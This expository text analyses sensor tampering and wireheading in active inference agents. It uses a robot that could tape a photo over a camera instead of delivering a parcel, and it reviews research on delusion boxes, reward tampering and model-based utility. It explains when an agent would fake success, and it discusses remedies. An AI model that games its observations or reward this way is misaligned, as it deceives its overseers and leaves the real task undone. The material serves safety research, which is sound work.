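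Finally, experimenters have to choose how to measure success. Total reward is appropriate if C only encodes a reward. It is the wrong measure for a patrol robot that should divide its time between rooms, because a reward maximiser could get the highest score by staying in the room with the highest reward.

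## When different states look the same to the agent

So far, the robot's sensors have made mistakes that the robot could not control. A robot that can reach its own sensors can also cause mistakes. Suppose the owner hangs a camera above the table in the study, where the parcel should go. It reads "delivered" when it sees the parcel on the table and "not delivered" when it sees an empty table. Instead of delivering anything, the robot could tape a photograph of the delivered parcel over the lens. With three hidden states, the likelihood matrix A is

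| Reading | Parcel on the table | Table empty, photo over the lens | Table empty, lens clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| "delivered" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "not delivered" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first two columns are identical, so the camera can't distinguish a delivery from a photo. Each column contains a single 1, so the ambiguity is zero for every plan and each score equals its risk.

Let C_o give "delivered" 0.99 and "not delivered" 0.01. A C_s of 0.98 for the parcel on the table and 0.01 for each of the other states is compatible with it, because 0.98 + 0.01 = 0.99. If both plans are certain to work, their scores are

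| Plan | G_o | G_s | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver the parcel | ln (1/0.99) = 0.010 | ln (1/0.98) = 0.020 | ln (0.99/0.98) = 0.010 |
| Tape up the photo | ln (1/0.99) = 0.010 | ln (1/0.01) = 4.605 | ln (0.99/0.01) = 4.595 |

The robot is indifferent between the two plans if its preferences are over observations, but if they are over states, the softmax rule gives the photo a probability of only about 1%.

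The difference between the scores is the gap derived earlier for compatible preferences. After taping up the photo, the robot is certain that the table is empty. An observer who sees "delivered" and assumes that the states follow C_s gives the photo a probability of only 0.01/0.99. The divergence between these two beliefs is ln 99, or 4.595. G_o omits this term, so it can't distinguish between the plans.

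### Why an agent might tamper with its sensors

The tie under G_o breaks as soon as delivering the parcel is slower or less reliable than taping up the photo. Suppose delivery takes five moves, the photo takes one, and the robot sums its scores over five time steps. Delivery produces four readings of "not delivered" and then one of "delivered", for a total G_o of 18.43. The photo produces five readings of "delivered", for a total of 0.05, so the robot tapes up the photo. Under G_s, delivery scores 18.44 and the photo 23.03, so the robot delivers the parcel.

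Ring and Orseau (2011) make a general version of this argument in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They imagine a "delusion box", any mechanism that lets an agent change its inputs before it receives them. Each action has one part that acts on the world and another, a small program, that rewrites whatever the world sends back.

Of the agents they consider, the goal-seeking one is most like the robot with a C_o. Its utility depends only on its observations, and the value of reaching the goal halves with every step of delay. Suppose the shortest faked sequence of observations that meets the goal takes m steps and the honest route takes L. If the agent believes with probability P that the box exists, using it is worth at least P × 2^−m. The honest route is worth at most 2^−L, so the agent uses the box once P exceeds 2^(m − L). If the photo takes one step and the delivery takes five,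 the threshold is 1/16, or about 6%. For a reinforcement learning agent whose honest reward averages r̄ out of a maximum of 1, the threshold is 1/(2 − r̄), or 67% when r̄ is 0.5.

The argument needs four premises:

1. The agent's score depends on the readings as they arrive, after any tampering.
2. The agent can tamper, and its model includes an action that it expects to work.
3. Tampering produces the preferred readings more quickly, cheaply or reliably than reaching the goal does.
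4. The agent doesn't need the true readings for anything else that it values.

Premise 2 fails for a simple robot whose hand-written B has no action for taping up photos. Ring and Orseau assume an agent that has already explored until it is sufficiently confident that the box exists. Whether Premise 3 holds depends on the task, since a table one step away may be easier to reach than a photograph.

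*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) examines premise 4 using the example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. If an agent plans with the same observations that determine its reward, faking them also removes information it needs to plan, so it has a reason not to tamper. It loses that reason if the two sets of observations are separate. Researchers in active inference commonly treat reward as one more observation, so an agent could fake the reward signal and still see everything else.

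Most of this literature is about planning agents that maximise expected reward or utility, not about active inference. But Premise 1 also applies to active inference with a C_o. *Active inference: demystified and compared* describes an agent that acts so that "the observed outcomes match prior preferences". Such an agent behaves more like a reward maximiser as its preferences get stronger, so the argument should also apply when C_o is concentrated. It applies less directly to the version of active inference in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, where agents minimise risk over external states.

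The forum post *Irrationality as a Defense Mechanism for Reward-hacking* discusses active inference directly. Its author asks what stops an agent that wants to observe many paperclips from connecting its sensors to a cheap paperclip simulator. One possible answer is that evolution has selected organisms with suitable preferences, but the author finds this incomplete because people are often unsure what they prefer. The author admits to knowing only part of the active inference literature.

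Researchers often call this kind of behaviour wireheading, after experiments in which rats stimulated the pleasure centres of their own brains and neglected to eat. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration, includes a grid world with a tile that lets the agent change its sensors so that every reward reads as about 10^16. This illustrates the incentive to wirehead, but in an environment where the designers provided the means. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (November 2025) described empirical demonstrations of wireheading as still limited.

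### Whether curiosity prevents tampering

G_o also rewards information gain, but in the example with two certain plans, the gain is zero for both, because the robot already knows which state it will reach. Ambiguity is also zero for both, so neither term gives the robot a reason to keep its lens clear.

If delivery takes one step but fails one time in ten, the robot learns from the camera reading whether it succeeded. Even with this information gain of 0.325 nats, delivery has a G_o of 0.144, against 0.010 for the photo, so the robot still prefers the photo. Information gain can reverse the order if the goal is weak enough. For example, if a clear lens would show "delivered" half the time, the robot prefers the clear lens to the photo only if C_o gives "delivered" a probability below 0.8. A designer could therefore prevent tampering by weakening the robot's preference for "delivered", but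 this would also weaken its reason to deliver the parcel.

Ring and Orseau reach a similar result for an agent that seeks only knowledge. It avoids constant use of the delusion box because it learns nothing about the rest of the world from readings it writes itself. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, adds that this result holds only if the box can't produce truly random observations. The agent values surprising readings, and random ones would always be surprising. Information gain in active inference is safer here. If a random picture reads "delivered" half the time, its entropy and ambiguity are both 0.693, so its information gain, the difference between them, is zero.

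Ambiguity can make tampering more attractive. Suppose the camera correctly recognises a real parcel only 95% of the time but always recognises the photo. With the same C_o, delivery has a risk of 0.041 and an ambiguity of 0.199, for a G_o of 0.240. The photo has no ambiguity and still scores 0.010.

Curiosity may also lead an agent to try tampering. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent that can't tell whether its reward follows a camera or the real satisfaction of its operators. An ordinary Bayesian agent would benefit from taking over the camera, because that would show which explanation is right. The paper proposes an agent that values each plan by the most pessimistic model it finds plausible. Taking over the camera would not satisfy the operators, so this agent gives tampering a low value and has no reason to test it. The same concern applies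 to active inference agents with a novelty term, which can favour an untried action because they don't know what it does.

### Moving the goal to the states

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposes a remedy that resembles preferences over states. The agent infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, and its utility depends on the states in that model.

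In one of Hibbard's two examples, the agent has to predict a variable that can be true or false and takes a new random value every four time steps. The agent can watch the variable or overwrite its own reading of it. If it watches, it can predict three steps out of four with certainty and has an even chance on the other, for an average score of 0.875. If it keeps overwriting the reading, it can only guess, and its average is 0.5. Overwriting can't raise the score, because the score depends on the variable and not on the reading.

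This agent has a reason to keep observing because of the random changes. Hibbard notes that in a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would no longer need to observe anything. It would then neither gain nor lose by fooling itself. The parcel robot can face a similar tie. If delivery takes more steps than it plans ahead, taping up the photo and doing nothing have the same G_s, because C_s assigns 0.01 to an empty table with or without the photo. A designer who wants to discourage tampering should assign less than 0.01 to the empty table with the photo.

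Hibbard argues from examples and gives no general proof. Whether the remedy works for the robot depends on what its model contains, how the designer specifies C_s, and how the robot evaluates its future beliefs.

### A model that leaves out the photo

A robot whose model has only two states, "parcel on the table" and "table empty", can't represent the photo. Its A is the identity matrix, so when the camera reads "delivered", it concludes that the parcel is on the table. If it tries taping up the photo, it wrongly learns that this action delivers parcels. With a C_s of 0.99 and 0.01, both plans again score 0.010. An experimenter who assumes exact observation therefore can't study this kind of tampering.

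Everitt and colleagues define tampering as a change, beyond the range the designer intended, in how observations relate to the features of the world that matter for the task. They measure it against these features because a camera always shows whatever is in front of it, even a picture. In the three-state model, the photo moves the robot into another state and A stays the same, whereas in the two-state model the photo makes A wrong.

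A robot that learns its own model will add the missing state only if it helps to predict readings. It would help if someone might later remove the photo, because the reading would then return to "not delivered", whereas after a real delivery it would stay at "delivered". Hibbard's agents similarly learn to distinguish a variable from their reading of it by overwriting the reading for a while and then seeing the original sequence resume. Everitt and colleagues state more generally that training a model to predict observations favors representing progress on a task only if some possible future observation would reveal that progress.

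In the web page *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard concedes that the remedy needs an accurate model, but replies that agents with inaccurate models will have simpler and more serious failures first. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair. This reply is reasonable for gross errors, but it doesn't help with the two-state robot, which predicts every reading correctly as long as nobody removes the photo.

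### A goal that includes the sensor

Even with all three states in the model, a designer can choose the wrong C_s. A C_s that assigns 0.495 to the parcel on the table, 0.495 to the photo and 0.01 to the empty table with a clear lens is also compatible with the original C_o, and both plans then score 0.703. Everitt and Hutter (2016) argue in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* that a utility function over states likewise gives no protection against wireheading if it rewards the state of the sensor itself.

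This could easily happen if an engineer shows the robot a picture of the delivered parcel and lets it infer the preferred state. If the robot starts out believing the three states are equally likely, it divides the preference equally between the delivery and the photo. The engineer can avoid this by fixing a prior belief that photos rarely cover the lens. With prior probabilities of 0.49 for the delivery, 0.01 for the photo and 0.50 for the third state, the inferred preference is 0.98 for the delivery and 0.02 for the photo. Stored pictures therefore preserve the goal through relearning only if the engineer also preserves a suitable prior.

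Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent has no reason to tamper if its utility depends only on the "inner state", meaning everything except the condition of the sensor. Their proof is about expected utility and does not carry over exactly to G_s. Suppose the model has four states, with the parcel on or off the table and the lens clear or covered. A designer who doesn't care about the lens might set C_s to 0.49 for each state with the parcel on the table and 0.01 for each of the others. Delivering the parcel and leaving the lens clear then gives a divergence of 0.713. Delivering it and covering the lens half the time gives only 0.020, and lower is better, because the resulting spread over states is closer to C_s. The designer can remove this effect by defining the preference over the parcel's position alone, so that delivery gives 0.020 whatever happens to the lens.

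### When the model changes

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers agents that replace their model, or ontology, with a better one. An agent faces an ontological crisis when its goal refers to states that the new model doesn't contain. For example, an agent that learned classical physics might have a goal about the movement of atoms, and a quantum model may have no clearly defined atoms. de Blanc's models have the same parts as a POMDP in active inference, but the paper is about decision-theoretic agents in general.

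Goals over observations avoid the crisis, just as they are unaffected by renumbering the states. De Blanc still finds them unsatisfactory, because an agent's builders care about changes in the world, and the agent may manipulate any signal that stands in for those changes. The designer therefore has to choose between a goal that keeps its definition when the model changes and one that can distinguish the parcel from the photo.

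de Blanc's own solution translates the goal. A program searches for a mapping between the states of the two models under which they make predictions as similar as possible, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. In the test case, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor that it believes has four positions, and then discovers that there are five. The best mapping from ten runs matched the ends with the ends and divided the new middle position about equally between the two old inner ones. The agent's goal remained the right end, as one would hope. de Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

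The method could fail if the two-state parcel robot learns that photos exist. A mapping that preserves predicted readings would match the new photo state with the old state "parcel on the table", because both produce "delivered". The translated goal would then value the photo as highly as a delivery. The old C_s doesn't help either, because it gave 0.99 to "parcel on the table" with no rule for dividing that number between a real parcel and a photo of one.

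In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth describes a similar difficulty with human values. People care about things they infer, such as whether other people are happy, rather than the light reaching their eyes. These things are hidden variables in a person's own model, and they may not match anything in an AI's model or in the world. For example, someone might want ghosts to be happy even though there are no ghosts. Accurate predictions don't solve the problem, because a model can fit what people sense without containing the hidden variables they care about.

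Wentworth also describes an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People give low ranks to worlds with visible mass graves, and the AI learns to keep mass killings out of the news. Like the camera, the people register only what is visible, so asking them to approve observations has the same weakness as C_o, even when their values concern hidden states.

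*Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which hidden variables can be translated reliably between models. Roughly, the variable must account for how parts of the world are related, and each part must carry enough information to identify the variable. A delivery might qualify if the camera, a scale under the table and the person who receives the parcel all provided evidence of it. A single camera could not provide this overlapping evidence. The paper describes its conditions as only a first step.

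### Judging plans by present beliefs

Preferences over states also fail if the agent scores a plan by what it will believe afterwards. Suppose the robot can tape up the photo and then erase its memory of doing so. It then considers photos rare again and gives the three states prior probabilities of 0.49, 0.01 and 0.50. When it reads "delivered", it becomes 98% sure that the parcel is on the table. This belief's divergence from C_s is only 0.014, lower than the 0.020 for a real delivery. If the robot instead scores the plan using its present belief, it predicts an empty table with a photo over the lens, and the score is 4.605.

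G_s uses the states the agent currently predicts for each policy, so a standard active inference agent meets this condition. A designer could lose this protection by training the agent to reach future beliefs that look successful.

Everitt and colleagues examine the same issue for rewards based on beliefs. A new model can reverse the goal by ordering its states differently, as in the earlier example of the renumbered rooms. An agent that anticipates this may try to stop its model from changing. A second kind of agent plans as if its present model will guide all its later choices. It has no motive to prevent the change, provided that its reward function stays fixed and its model affects the world only through the agent's actions. An active inference agent that plans with its current A and B is more like this second kind. Everitt and colleagues add that even the second kind needs a reward function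 that interprets its beliefs correctly, so judging plans by present beliefs can't make up for a badly specified C_s.

Hibbard considers whether an agent would rewrite its own goal to make self-deception attractive. The agent has no reason to make this change if it judges the change by its present utility function, modifies itself only for a strict improvement, and runs in an environment that can't read or alter its program. A robot that can reach its own computer with its arm doesn't meet the last condition.

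### Protecting goals over observations

A designer who has to use preferences over observations can still make tampering less attractive. Everitt and colleagues show that if some fixed sequence of actions reliably completes the task, a reward based on the full history of actions and observations can avoid the problem. In the extreme case, it rewards only that exact sequence. They acknowledge that this would be impractical, because a designer who knew the sequence could program it directly.

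Everitt and Hutter propose treating the reward signal as evidence of what the designer wants. The agent may take an action only if the reward it predicts matches the reward implied by its beliefs about what the designer wants. Taping up a photo makes a high reward certain whatever the designer wants, so the rule forbids it. In a simulation with 20 states, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent always chose a state with a tampered sensor that reported the maximum reward. Under most settings, an agent following the rule could choose only states with a working sensor. So far, the theory covers only an agent that takes a single action.

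*Irrationality as a Defense Mechanism for Reward-hacking* suggests that conflicting preferences may protect people. The post describes Alice, who wants to see herself as successful and so avoids applying to a prestigious university that might reject her. She also wants a friend to see her as successful, which may lead her to apply. The author has not yet tested the idea. The protection may come less from the conflict itself than from Alice's inability to satisfy both wishes with the same self-deception.

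An engineer can give the robot a similar check by adding a scale under the table. Suppose C_o assigns 0.97 to the combination of "delivered" and "weight on the table", and 0.01 to each of the other three combinations. The photo alone now has a G_o of 4.605 and a delivery has 0.030, so the robot delivers the parcel even though its preferences are still over observations. If the robot can also put a brick on the scale, using the photo and the brick together ties with a delivery again, at 0.030.
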